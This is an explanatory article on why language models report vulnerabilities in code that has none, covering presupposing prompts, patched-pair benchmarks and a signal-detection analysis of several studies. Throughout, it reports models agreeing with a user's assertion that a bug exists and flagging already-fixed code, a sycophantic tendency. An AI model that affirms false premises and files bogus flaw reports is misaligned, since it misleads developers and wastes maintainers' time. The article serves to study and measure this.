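# False vulnerability reports from language models that are asked to find a bug

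## What it means to presuppose a bug, and how false alarms are counted

Software developers and security researchers use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to search source code for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as crash, leak data or run the attacker's code. Some of these searches succeed. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The paper also lists review tools that send each proposed code change to a model before a project accepts it.

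Language models report vulnerabilities that do not exist, both in code that never had a flaw and in code whose flaw the developers have already fixed. This happens partly because a request such as "Find the vulnerability" assumes that there is one, and a model may respond as if that were true. But some models also call sound code vulnerable when the request assumes nothing, and that problem needs a separate explanation and remedy.

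### One function and three questions

The function below, in the programming language C, copies a name into a record that has room for 32 bytes.

```c
struct user { char name[32]; };

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
    u->name[len] = '\0';
}
```

C does not check the size of a copy. If a caller passes a `len` of 40, `memcpy` writes past the end of `name` and over whatever lies beyond it in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The fix, or patch, is a missing bounds check:

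```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    if (len >= sizeof(u->name))
        return;
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
    u->name[len] = '\0';
}
```

The patched version rejects any name longer than 31 bytes, which leaves one byte for the zero that ends a C string. Now suppose that someone shows a model only this patched version, along with one of these requests:

- "Is this code safe or vulnerable?"
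- "Identify violations of secure coding guidelines."
- "This code contains a buffer overflow. Find it."

A neutral question gives both possible answers without favoring either, as in "Safe or vulnerable?" Shahriar and colleagues used nearly the same words for their baseline, asking models to review code "to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable".

The request about guidelines is harder to classify. It does not claim that a violation exists, and "none" would be a proper reply, but it directs the model to look only for faults. It also changes the standard, because guidelines often require more than the absence of a vulnerability. A strict reviewer could point out that `set_name` never checks whether `src` is a null pointer and doesn't tell the caller when it rejects a name, though neither flaw necessarily helps an attacker. So a model could answer the guideline request accurately and still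 mark safe code as vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues tested this wording against a reassuring counterpart, "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and acknowledge that the two are different tasks and not logically equivalent.

A user who writes "This code contains a buffer overflow" has asserted that a flaw exists and named its type, leaving only its location open. If the code has no such flaw, a truthful model has to contradict the user. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prompt in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*. They told the model that the code had a vulnerability of a named type and asked it to identify where. They also tested a milder version, in which they wrote "I think there might be a security issue" and asked the model to check.

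A presupposing question is a request that takes a flaw for granted or tells the model to look only for flaws. The guideline request and the overflow request both fit this definition, although the overflow request presupposes much more.

Baselines also differ between studies. Mitropoulos and colleagues label one of their prompts "neutral", but it asks the model to review the code "for potential security vulnerabilities" and doesn't mention that there may be none. That is less open than the baseline of Shahriar and colleagues. Researchers measure the effect of a presupposing question against a baseline, so a baseline that already leans toward finding flaws makes the measured effect smaller.

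In both studies the model had to fill in a fixed form with a yes-or-no field for "vulnerable", so it could answer "no" even to the most loaded prompt. Someone who types "find the buffer overflow" into a chat window usually doesn't provide such a field.

### Flags, and what would back them up

A flag is a model's verdict that a piece of code is vulnerable. A flag on the original `set_name` is easy to back up, because a short program that passes in a forty-byte name will show the overflow when run under a memory checker. Such a program is a proof of concept, meaning an input or program that triggers the claimed flaw so that others can check it. No name of any length will overflow the patched version. If the model's user still reports a flag on that version to the software's maintainers, the result is a bogus report, meaning a vulnerability report that describes a flaw that does not exist or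 has no security effect. Maintainers call AI-written bogus reports "AI slop".

Real vulnerabilities that become public usually receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies a public record of one vulnerability in one piece of software. For example, CVE-2024-3094 is the backdoor that a trusted maintainer planted in the compression package XZ Utils. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a class of weakness. The overflow in `set_name` belongs to CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, along with thousands of similar mistakes in unrelated programs.

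### Affirmation bias and over-reporting

If the model flags the patched `set_name` in reply to "This code contains a buffer overflow. Find it.", someone also has to ask the same model the neutral question about the same code to find out what went wrong.

If the model then reports no flaw in the function, the wording changed its answer. This is affirmation bias, the tendency to answer that a flaw is present because the question suggests it. Shahriar and colleagues treat it as a framing effect, and Mitropoulos and colleagues treat it as confirmation bias. Other researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with what a user appears to believe.

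If the model also flags the function under the neutral question, there is no sign that the wording caused the false alarm. A model that does this across many samples is over-reporting, meaning that it flags far more code as vulnerable than is vulnerable, however the question is worded. A more careful question can fix affirmation bias but not over-reporting, so a user who mistakes over-reporting for affirmation bias will waste time rewriting prompts.

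### The arithmetic of false alarms

One function is too little to go on, partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Researchers therefore put each question to a model about hundreds of samples, some vulnerable and some not, and compute three rates:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{vulnerable samples flagged}}{\text{all vulnerable samples}}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{samples without the vulnerability flagged}}{\text{all samples without the vulnerability}}$$

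$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{vulnerable samples flagged}}{\text{all samples flagged}}$$

Take an invented model and 100 functions like `set_name`, each in its vulnerable and its patched version. The counts might come out like this:

| Question | Vulnerable versions flagged (of 100) | Patched versions flagged (of 100) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 70 | 80% | 70% | 80/150 = 53% |
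| Presupposing | 90 | 82 | 90% | 82% | 90/172 = 52% |

The 70 false flags in the neutral row are over-reporting. Affirmation bias is the increase from 70 to 82, or 12 percentage points. Anyone who tried only the presupposing question would see 82 false flags and might well blame the wording for all of them, although the neutral question also produces 70.

The presupposing question also raised recall, but precision, shown in the last column, hardly changed. The model became more likely to call any sample "vulnerable", a kind of shift that Shahriar and colleagues compare to turning a volume knob. When half the samples are vulnerable, a model that flagged every one would have 100% recall and 50% precision, so at 52% precision a flag carries almost no information.

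The measured effect of wording depends on which prompts a researcher compares. Mitropoulos and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate under their neutral prompt from the rate under a prompt that suggests a bug. Shahriar and colleagues report the gap between an alarming prompt and a reassuring one. That gap can include flags that the reassuring prompt suppressed as well as flags that the alarming prompt added, and only a comparison with their neutral results separates the two. A high false-positive rate under the neutral prompt also limits the effect that can be measured. If a model already flags 95 of 100 patched functions under a neutral prompt, a suggestive prompt can add at most five more, so the model's measured affirmation bias will be small however suggestible it is.

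None of the three rates depends on the model's reasons for flagging a function. A flag on a vulnerable function raises recall even if the model describes a different flaw that doesn't exist. To address this, Mitropoulos and colleagues manually compared every flag on vulnerable code with the actual fix.

### Why researchers test on patched pairs

A patched pair is two versions of the same code, one with a known vulnerability and one after the fix, like the two versions of `set_name`. Both versions call `memcpy` and only the check differs, so a model that relies on general features of the code, such as its length or its calls to `memcpy`, will flag both. A test that mixed vulnerable functions with unrelated harmless ones would be easier to build, but such a model could score well on it, because vulnerable C functions may tend to be longer or to call `memcpy` more often.

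Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that security fixes are often as small as a different buffer size, a corrected data type or an added check. They sort a model's answers on each pair of vulnerable and patched versions into four outcomes. The model can get both right, flag both, clear both, or reverse them by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the patched one.

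These outcomes connect to the rates above. Recall is the share of pairs that the model gets right plus the share where it flags both. The false-positive rate is the share where it flags both plus the share it reverses. Subtract one from the other and the "flags both" pairs cancel:

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} = \text{share right} - \text{share reversed}$$

For the invented model under the neutral question, the difference is 10 points. It cleared only 30 patched versions, so it got between 10 and 30 of the 100 pairs right. Tossing a coin for each function would get about 25. A model can therefore have 80% recall without being able to tell the fixed code from the broken code.

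Patched pairs have become the usual test for this reason. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) argues that a model that really reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses such pairs as a shared benchmark for several detection systems.

### PrimeVul and CrossVul

Both of those papers draw their pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that Ding and colleagues built to provide more reliable labels than earlier collections. The standard method had been to find a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixed a vulnerability, and to label every function it changed as vulnerable before the change. But such commits often tidy up neighbouring code too, and this method wrongly labels that code as vulnerable. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable if it is the only one that the fixing commit changed.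 It also does so if the vulnerability's description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels from the single-function rule were correct, as were 92% of those from the database rule.

Ding and colleagues paired a vulnerable function with its patched version only if the two share at least 80% of their text. They list 564 test pairs, but Shahriar and colleagues, who ran their experiments on the paired test split, count 435. The public release is probably smaller than the one Ding and colleagues describe, since *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) also found fewer pairs available overall, 3,789 against the original 5,480.

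Half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable. Real code is nothing like that, and neither is the full PrimeVul collection, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones. The share of all examined code that is in fact vulnerable is the base rate, here about 3%. Precision depends on it heavily. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

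The hypothetical model, with 80% recall and a 70% false-positive rate, has 53% precision on the pairs but just over 3% on the full collection, even though it behaves the same way on both. Accuracy would hide this problem, because a tool that never flagged anything would classify 97% of these functions correctly. Ding and colleagues propose a much stricter measure, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its false-positive rate is kept to 0.5% or less.

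*CrossVul* (Nikitopoulos, Dritsa and colleagues, 2021) contains whole vulnerable source files in more than 40 programming languages, with the patched version and CVE number for each. To build their test set from it, Mitropoulos and colleagues kept only fixes that changed a single file, then drew 250 pairs at random from five groups: out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes in C, SQL injection in PHP, and cross-site scripting in PHP and in JavaScript. (SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and cross-site scripting lets an attacker insert code into a web page.) Three of the vulnerable files contained only a "404: Not Found" message, which left 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones.

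The labels in CrossVul are weaker than those in PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier check in which only 47.8% of the functions CrossVul labeled vulnerable really were. That figure probably overstates the problem for Mitropoulos and colleagues, who judged files instead of functions. If a commit fixes a vulnerability and changes one file, the flaw was most likely in that file. Their test is demanding because a model has to notice a few lines in a long file. The median file has 707 lines and the median patch has five.

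With any dataset, a patched file may contain real bugs other than the one that was fixed, so the method can overstate the false-positive rate. Mitropoulos and colleagues found that a quarter of the flags they checked on patched files were real bugs.

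## How the wording of the question moves the verdict

Shahriar and colleagues kept the code the same and changed only the text around it, so any change in a model's verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the text. All eight models they tested flagged more patched functions when told to look for violations than when asked a neutral question, with increases of 7 to 37 percentage points.

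### The experiment

Anyone can download five of the eight models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next, Mistral Small 3, LLaMA 3.3 and LLaMA 4 Maverick. The other three, GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are commercial. The same standing instruction told each model to act as a security reviewer. Each prompt then combined a short instruction, the only part that varied, with the code and a form for the verdict, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words.

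The baseline was the neutral question, which Shahriar and colleagues compared with two pairs of alternatives, each with a reassuring and an alarming version.

One pair, the two requests about secure coding guidelines, changes the task. The model has to "verify that the code follows" the guidelines under the compliance wording, but "identify potential violations of" them under the violation-seeking wording, which is a mild presupposing question.

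The other pair keeps the neutral question and puts a sentence about consequences before it. The reassuring sentence is about avoiding false alarms, and states that correctly identifying safe code "keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" and prevents needless delays. The alarming sentence is about missed bugs: "Failing to identify vulnerable code can result in a security breach".

In other conditions the researchers varied who had supposedly written the code, or whether it had supposedly passed an earlier check.

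They ran every instruction on the 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. They also used 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples from CleanVul, which has no patched versions, so it can only be used to measure recall. To see how much the results vary by chance, they repeated the experiment three times on 180 vulnerable and 180 patched functions with every model except Gemini, which was too slow. The gaps in recall between alarming and reassuring prompts had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs, so a gap of two or three points for a single model could easily be chance. Most of the gaps were far larger, and all were statistically significant in all three languages.

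### What the violation-seeking wording did

The table gives the share of functions that each model flagged under the neutral and the violation-seeking wording, in percent.

| Model | Patched, neutral | Patched, violation-seeking | Vulnerable, neutral | Vulnerable, violation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.9 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 38.2 | 74.8 | 39.3 | 75.5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 49.4 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 68.1 |
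| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.5 | ≈ 92 | 73.1 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ≈ 80 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 96.7 |
| Mistral 3 | 83.1 | 96.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 86.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 | 94.2 |
| LLaMA 4 | 90.8 | 99.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

The two approximate values come from arithmetic. When half the samples are vulnerable, recall $r$ and precision $p$ determine the false-positive rate:

$$f = r\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With the violation-seeking wording, Claude's recall of 92.41% and precision of 50.19% give a false-positive rate of about 92%. With the neutral wording, Gemini's recall of 91.71% and precision of 53.42% give a rate of about 80%. The paper prints two values for GPT 5.2's recall with the neutral wording, 90.09% and 93.79%. The table uses 90.09% because it fits the precision and false-positive rate printed beside it.

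On average, the violation-seeking wording raised recall by 16 points and the false-positive rate by about 20 points. LLaMA 3.3 was the only model whose recall rose more than its false-positive rate, and the difference was about one point.

DeepSeek flagged about 142 of the 435 vulnerable functions under the neutral question and about 282 under the violation-seeking wording. Its flags on patched functions rose from about 121 to about 280. The violation-seeking wording therefore roughly doubled the number of vulnerable functions flagged, but slightly more than half of the roughly 300 additional flags were on code whose flaw the developers had already fixed.

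Most false alarms from the last four models in the table are over-reporting, since they flagged about 80% or more of the patched functions even under the neutral question. The wording matters much more for DeepSeek and Qwen, whose false-positive rates roughly doubled when it changed.

The effect also appears outside C and C++. Recall rose for all eight models in both Java and Python, and DeepSeek's recall in Java doubled from 31.6% to 63.2%. Without patched versions of the code, though, nobody can tell how many false flags accompanied the increase.

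### How much of the rise comes from the guidelines

The wording that asks for violations directs the model to faults, but it also introduces the guidelines' stricter standard, which could produce more flags even if the model has no bias toward answering "yes".

The compliance wording helps separate these influences because it mentions the same guidelines without telling the model to look for faults. DeepSeek flagged 27.9% of patched functions under the neutral question, 44.6% under the compliance wording and 64.3% under the violation-seeking wording. Nearly half of its increase appeared when the prompt mentioned guidelines, even in a reassuring way. Qwen's rates were 38.2%, 44.4% and 74.8%, so most of its increase came with the instruction to look for violations. LLaMA 3.3 and GPT 5.2 flagged fewer patched functions under the compliance wording than under the neutral question.

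Averaged over all eight models, the compliance wording raised the false-positive rate by less than 2 points, and the violation-seeking wording raised it by another 18. So a stricter standard probably explains little of the average effect, although it may explain a good deal of the effect for DeepSeek. However, the compliance wording is also reassuring, which may cancel some of the stricter standard's effect.

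*FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark for framing effects, follows the usual definition in psychology, in which a framing effect is a change in people's decisions when someone presents logically equivalent options differently. The two guideline requests aren't logically equivalent, so the difference between their results isn't a framing effect under this definition, and some of it may be a model doing what the user asked.

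### More flags, but no better sorting

A wording that made models more careful would raise recall without raising the false-positive rate. Shahriar and colleagues looked for this in 48 comparisons, covering eight models and two pairs of prompts for each of three influences: framing, the supposed author, and the supposed result of an earlier check. In each, they measured how much recall and the false-positive rate differed between the alarming and the reassuring prompt.

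The differences in recall and false positive rate were nearly equal. A regression line through the 48 points has a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), so each additional percentage point of recall came with about one additional point in the false positive rate. The correlation was 0.965. Precision therefore hardly changed. It was between 49% and 54% under the neutral question and between 49% and 52% under the violation-seeking wording, on a test where flagging everything gives 50%.

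The stated author of the code affected verdicts less uniformly than framing did. Mistral flagged 23.5 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when the prompt named a newly hired junior developer as the author than when it named a principal security engineer. About three quarters of that gap came from the engineer attribution lowering the rate below the neutral result, and the rest came from the junior attribution raising it. GPT 5.2 flagged slightly more of the code attributed to the engineer, but its recall and false positives still moved together.

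Older models showed a similar pattern. In *Beyond prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on 77 vulnerable Java methods and the fixed version of each. They worded the question in ten ways, then inverted each wording to ask about the absence of vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5 flagged 64 vulnerable and 64 fixed methods when told to check the code "for any vulnerabilities", but 43 vulnerable and 34 fixed methods when told to check "if no vulnerabilities are present". Inverting the wording reduced its flags on fixed methods in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was "Does the code below have no vulnerabilities?", which raised them from 40 to 61. Precision stayed between 50% and 56% across all twenty wordings.

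That exception suggests that a prompt's tone is not a reliable guide to its effect on the verdict. A question about the absence of flaws sounds reassuring, but a double negative may confuse a model, or the word "vulnerabilities" may affect the answer more than the "no" in front of it. These results aren't enough to distinguish between such explanations.

Related evidence comes from code smells, which are signs of poor design and usually not security flaws. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), two models changed between 40% and 72% of their decisions when only the wording changed. These figures count changes in both directions, so they do not show whether the models became more likely to report a smell.

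### Threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates readiness to flag from ability to discriminate. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft. An operator who reports every blip misses no aircraft but raises constant false alarms, while one who reports only the brightest blips raises few false alarms but misses many aircraft, even though both may be equally able to tell aircraft from other blips.

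Suppose a model scores each function by the strength of the evidence for a flaw and flags every function whose score exceeds a threshold. Vulnerable functions score higher than patched ones on average, but the two groups' scores overlap. The distance between the average scores, called the sensitivity and written $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures how well the model distinguishes the groups. The position of the threshold, $c$, reflects how much evidence the model needs to flag a function.

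Nobody needs to see these numbers to estimate $d'$ and $c$. If each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$ are enough:

$$d' = z(r) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(r) + z(f)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The formulas follow from placing the average of the patched functions at 0, the average of the vulnerable functions at $d'$ and the threshold at $k$, with the spread of the curves as the unit of length. The share of patched functions above the threshold, $f$, then satisfies $z(f) = -k$, and the share of vulnerable functions above it, $r$, satisfies $z(r) = d' - k$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $d'$. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives $c = k - d'/2$, the distance of the threshold from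 the midpoint between the two averages. A positive $c$ means that the model flags a function only on strong evidence, and a negative $c$ means that weak evidence is enough.

For DeepSeek under the neutral question:

$$d' = z(0.326) - z(0.279) = -0.45 + 0.59 = 0.14$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(-0.45 - 0.59) = +0.52$$

Under the violation-seeking wording:

$$d' = z(0.649) - z(0.643) = 0.38 - 0.37 \approx 0.02$$

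$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.38 + 0.37) \approx -0.37$$

DeepSeek's threshold for flagging a function, $c$, fell by 0.89, which changed its bias from against flagging to toward it. Its ability to discriminate, $d'$, was already close to zero and did not improve. With 435 functions in each group, sampling error can move $d'$ by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so the drop from 0.14 to 0.02 could be due to chance. The change in $c$ is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

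The same calculation for all eight models gives:

| Model | d′, neutral | d′, violation-seeking | c, neutral | c, violation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | +0.52 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.29 | −0.68 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.48 | −1.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.27 | −1.11 | −1.71 |
| Mistral 3 | −0.06 | −0.37 | −0.93 | −1.60 |
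| GPT 5.2 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −1.18 | −1.54 |
| LLaMA 4 | 0.03 | −0.51 | −1.34 | −2.10 |

Every threshold fell. Gemini had the highest sensitivity, 0.55 under the neutral question. At that value, a randomly chosen vulnerable function would show stronger evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen patched one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The threshold scale also shows shifts that are hard to see in percentages. LLaMA 4's false-positive rate rose by only 8 points, about as much as GPT 5.2's, because it started at 90.8%, close to the maximum. But its threshold moved about twice as far as GPT 5.2's. The exact figure is unreliable, since LLaMA 4 cleared only four of the 435 patched functions under the violation-seeking wording, and a few different verdicts would change $c$ noticeably. Its negative $d'$, which would mean that it flagged fixed code more readily than broken code,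 is uncertain for the same reason.

### Did the models get worse?

Sensitivity fell in seven of the eight models, so the violation-seeking wording may have made them worse at the task. Some of the fall may come from the formulas, which assume that the evidence varies equally among vulnerable and patched functions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested that assumption on three language models that had to tell correct factual answers from incorrect ones, and the assumption failed for all three.

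The test uses the line that appears when a researcher plots $z(r)$ against $z(f)$ for many thresholds. Equal spreads give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope $s$ below 1, the calculated $d'$ shrinks whenever the threshold falls, even if the model discriminates exactly as well as before:

$$z(r) = a + s\,z(f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d' = a - (1-s)\,z(f)$$

DeepSeek's $z(f)$ rose by 0.95. With a slope of 0.84, that rise alone would lower $d'$ by 0.15, slightly more than the actual drop of 0.12. So the table is weak evidence that the models got worse, and they could even have improved slightly. Neither change would matter much to someone who has to read the flags, because only about half of them were on vulnerable functions under either wording.

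Another reason for doubt is that most of these models could barely tell vulnerable from patched functions to begin with, and perhaps better wording only helps a model that has some ability to draw on. Research on refusals makes this less likely. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same formulas to 13 models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. The models did this well, with an average $d'$ of about 2.4. When the researchers made the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's request) more specific and added a default for doubtful cases, the average threshold for refusing fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which was not statistically significant.

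Changing the kind of system prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on sensitivity than on the threshold. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasized refusal than under prompts that emphasized answering. The 13 included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than any model in the vulnerability experiment, though Gupta and Tanwisuth could test those two on only about 30 requests each.

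In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers told models how common each class of text was before asking them to judge individual texts. They too found that such manipulations mainly moved the threshold, which they describe as "a property of the model together with the prompt". The wording of the base rate also mattered. One version of Google's Gemma 3 4B shifted about half as far under one wording as under another that gave the same information.

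DeepSeek's false-positive rate was 28% with one reasonable question and 64% with another, so it makes little sense to give a single rate for a model.

### Warnings about missed bugs and false alarms

Warning models about missed bugs and the consequences of a breach did not make them flag more code on average. When the warning came before the neutral question, average recall on the C and C++ functions fell by 0.23 points. The effect varied by model, with DeepSeek's recall rising by nearly 8 points and LLaMA 3.3's falling by nearly 7.

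The sentence about false alarms had a large effect on every model, and average recall and the false-positive rate both fell by about 25 points. LLaMA 3.3 changed the most. It flagged about half of all functions under the neutral question, but with the sentence about false alarms it flagged only 46 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 30 of the patched ones. Its precision was 61%, the highest in the framing experiment, but it missed nearly 90% of the vulnerable functions.

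Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with the danger of a missed bug, so a reminder adds nothing. They also suggest that requests for a security review don't usually mention the problems false alarms cause, so mentioning them makes models more likely to call code safe. This would explain the asymmetry, but the researchers did not test it directly.

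Raising the threshold can be rational, since under signal detection theory the best threshold is higher when false alarms are more harmful. A human reviewer who heard that false alarms were delaying the team would probably also report fewer doubtful cases. But the sentence included no figures comparing the harm of a delay with that of a breach, and nothing in it justifies a drop as large as LLaMA 3.3's. The result also shows that an alarming tone is not enough to increase flags. The violation-seeking wording, which changes what the model has to look for, had a much larger effect on flags than a vivid warning before an otherwise neutral question.

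### Which flaws are most affected

Some flaws are visible in a single line or a familiar pattern. A model can recognize the missing check in the unpatched `set_name`, for example, without working out what the rest of the program does. But to find a division by zero, a reviewer may have to follow a variable through several branches to see whether it can be zero when the division happens.

Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common classes of weakness in their data into reasoning-dependent and pattern-matchable ones. They counted a class as reasoning-dependent if finding it requires tracking the program's state, the lifetimes of objects, exceptional control flow or conditions on arithmetic. Two of the researchers sorted the classes independently. They disagreed only on race conditions and resolved the disagreement by discussion.

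The gap in recall between the violation-seeking and compliance wordings averaged 23 points for reasoning-dependent classes and 18 for pattern-matchable ones. The gap was largest, at 30 points, for reachable assertions, where an attacker can trigger a check that halts the program, and smallest, at 12 points, for out-of-bounds writes. Not every class followed the trend, since race conditions count as pattern-matchable but had the third-largest gap.

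The difference was wider when the researchers compared the violation-seeking wording with the neutral question. Recall rose by 11 points for the reasoning-dependent classes and by 4 for the pattern-matchable ones. Part of the reason is that the pattern-matchable classes had less room for improvement, since models already flagged about 91% of those flaws under the neutral question, against 79% of reasoning-dependent ones. Shahriar and colleagues also think the evidence for a subtle flaw is more likely to be close to the threshold, where a small shift is enough to reverse the verdict.

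This difference nearly disappeared when the prompt included the sentence about false alarms. Recall fell by 30 points for reasoning-dependent classes and 27 for pattern-matchable ones, so the sentence made the models flag fewer flaws, even ones they otherwise found easily.

These figures all come from vulnerable functions, so they do not show whether false alarms shift in the same way. A similar shift is plausible, because recall and false positives were closely linked across the whole experiment.

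### Perhaps the wording prompts a closer look

One could reasonably object that a change of verdict is no sign of bias, because a hint can be useful information. If a colleague says that a beginner wrote some code, or that the code may violate a guideline, a careful reviewer will spend longer on it and find more.

Shahriar and colleagues reply that looking more closely at sound code should not increase false positives, but in their experiment false positives increased almost exactly as much as recall. They also point out that a reassuring context cannot remove a flaw, yet models given such a context cleared vulnerable functions that they had flagged under the neutral question. When models newly flagged a vulnerable function, they often described a different flaw, which the code did not have.

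Patched code can contain other real bugs that the dataset's labels omit. A model that examines the code more closely could find these bugs and so raise its measured false-positive rate.

If the violation-seeking wording made the models look more closely, they should also find more of the known flaws. Patched functions no longer contain those flaws, so the gap between recall and the false-positive rate should widen. Instead, it shrank from about 5 points to less than 1 for DeepSeek and from about 10 points to less than 1 for Claude. It widened only for LLaMA 3.3, by about a point. Unlabeled bugs might account for some of the new flags on patched functions, but they can't explain why the models became no better at telling the two versions apart.

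### Isolated functions and ten-word explanations

The models saw each function alone, without the code that calls it. Someone who sees only the original `set_name` cannot know whether every caller already limits the length of the name. A cautious reviewer might therefore flag many functions that are safe in the full program, and might clear them after reading the rest of the code. The experiment can't show how much the wording would matter if the models could read the whole repository.

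The form also left little room for analysis. It instructed the models to write nothing before the verdict and to limit the explanation to ten words, a cap that Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge may constrain a model's reasoning. A model that first traced each value through the function in writing might rely less on the question's wording, but older evidence gives this idea little support. When Hinrichs and colleagues had GPT-3.5 think step by step before answering, its average precision was 51%, compared with 52% without that step. However, GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, many of which are trained to reason at length, so its result is weak evidence about how they would perform.

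Neither framing pair contains an outright claim that the code has a bug. The closest statement in the experiment was that an earlier check had marked the code as vulnerable. This statement increased flags for most of the models but decreased them for GPT 5.2.

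## Why a neutral question often gets the same answer

Mitropoulos and colleagues told six models that a file had a vulnerability of a named type and asked where it was, although the developers had already fixed that vulnerability. Five of the six models did not flag significantly more files than they did under a neutral prompt. Those five had already flagged at least 88% of the fixed files under the neutral prompt, which left little room for an increase.

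### Five prompts on the same files

Each model judged all 497 files from CrossVul, vulnerable and patched, once under each of five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, one weakly hinted at a bug, and one asserted a named vulnerability. The other two were reassuring. The milder one expressed a belief that the code was secure, and the stronger one stated that the code "has been reviewed and is free of" the named type of vulnerability and asked the model to confirm this.

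To flag a file, a model had to answer "yes", give a line number and copy out the code it reported as faulty. The table shows the percentage of patched files that each model flagged.

| Model | Neutral | Bug asserted | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.8 | 97.6 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.2 | 97.6 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.8 | 96.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0 | 92.1 | +4.1 |
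| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 90.3 | −5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 82.0 | +13.6 |

Only Haiku's change is statistically significant. Haiku flagged 171 of the 250 patched files under the neutral prompt and 205 when the user asserted a bug. Surprisingly, it flagged only 108 (43.2%) when the user suspected one.

The neutral prompt may have pushed Haiku harder toward flagging code than the hint of a bug did, which would explain why the hint reduced the number of flags. The neutral prompt told the model to review the code "for potential security vulnerabilities", whereas the hint only asked it to check a suspicion, which may be easier to answer with "no". This is a guess that the experiment can't confirm.

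All of these rates include some flags on real bugs of another kind. Such flags made up 57.5% of those that the researchers checked for Claude Opus 4.5. If that share holds for all of its flags, Opus falsely flagged about 37% of the patched files, compared with the 88% it flagged in total.

### A ceiling on the measured effect

Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini cleared only eight of the 250 patched files. Telling it that a bug existed could therefore add at most eight flags, and it added two. The increase would have been significant under the researchers' two-proportion test only if the model had flagged at least seven of those eight files, so a finding of "no significant effect" was almost guaranteed.

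A fairer measure is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If $f_0$ is the false-positive rate under the neutral prompt and $f_1$ is the rate when the user asserts a bug, this share is

$$\frac{f_1 - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

It comes to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, 50% for DeepSeek, 44% for Gemini, 34% for Opus and 43% for Haiku. Haiku's increase in percentage points was more than three times that of any other model, but its share here is within the range of the others. The shares are rough, since GPT-4o-mini's depends on eight files and DeepSeek's on twelve. The experiment could not have found a large effect in the four models other than Haiku, and even these rough shares are enough to show that it did not find them immune to suggestion.

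The ceiling can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell. The drop may be chance, or naming a flaw may narrow the question, so that a model told to locate an SQL injection answers "no" when it finds only some other problem.

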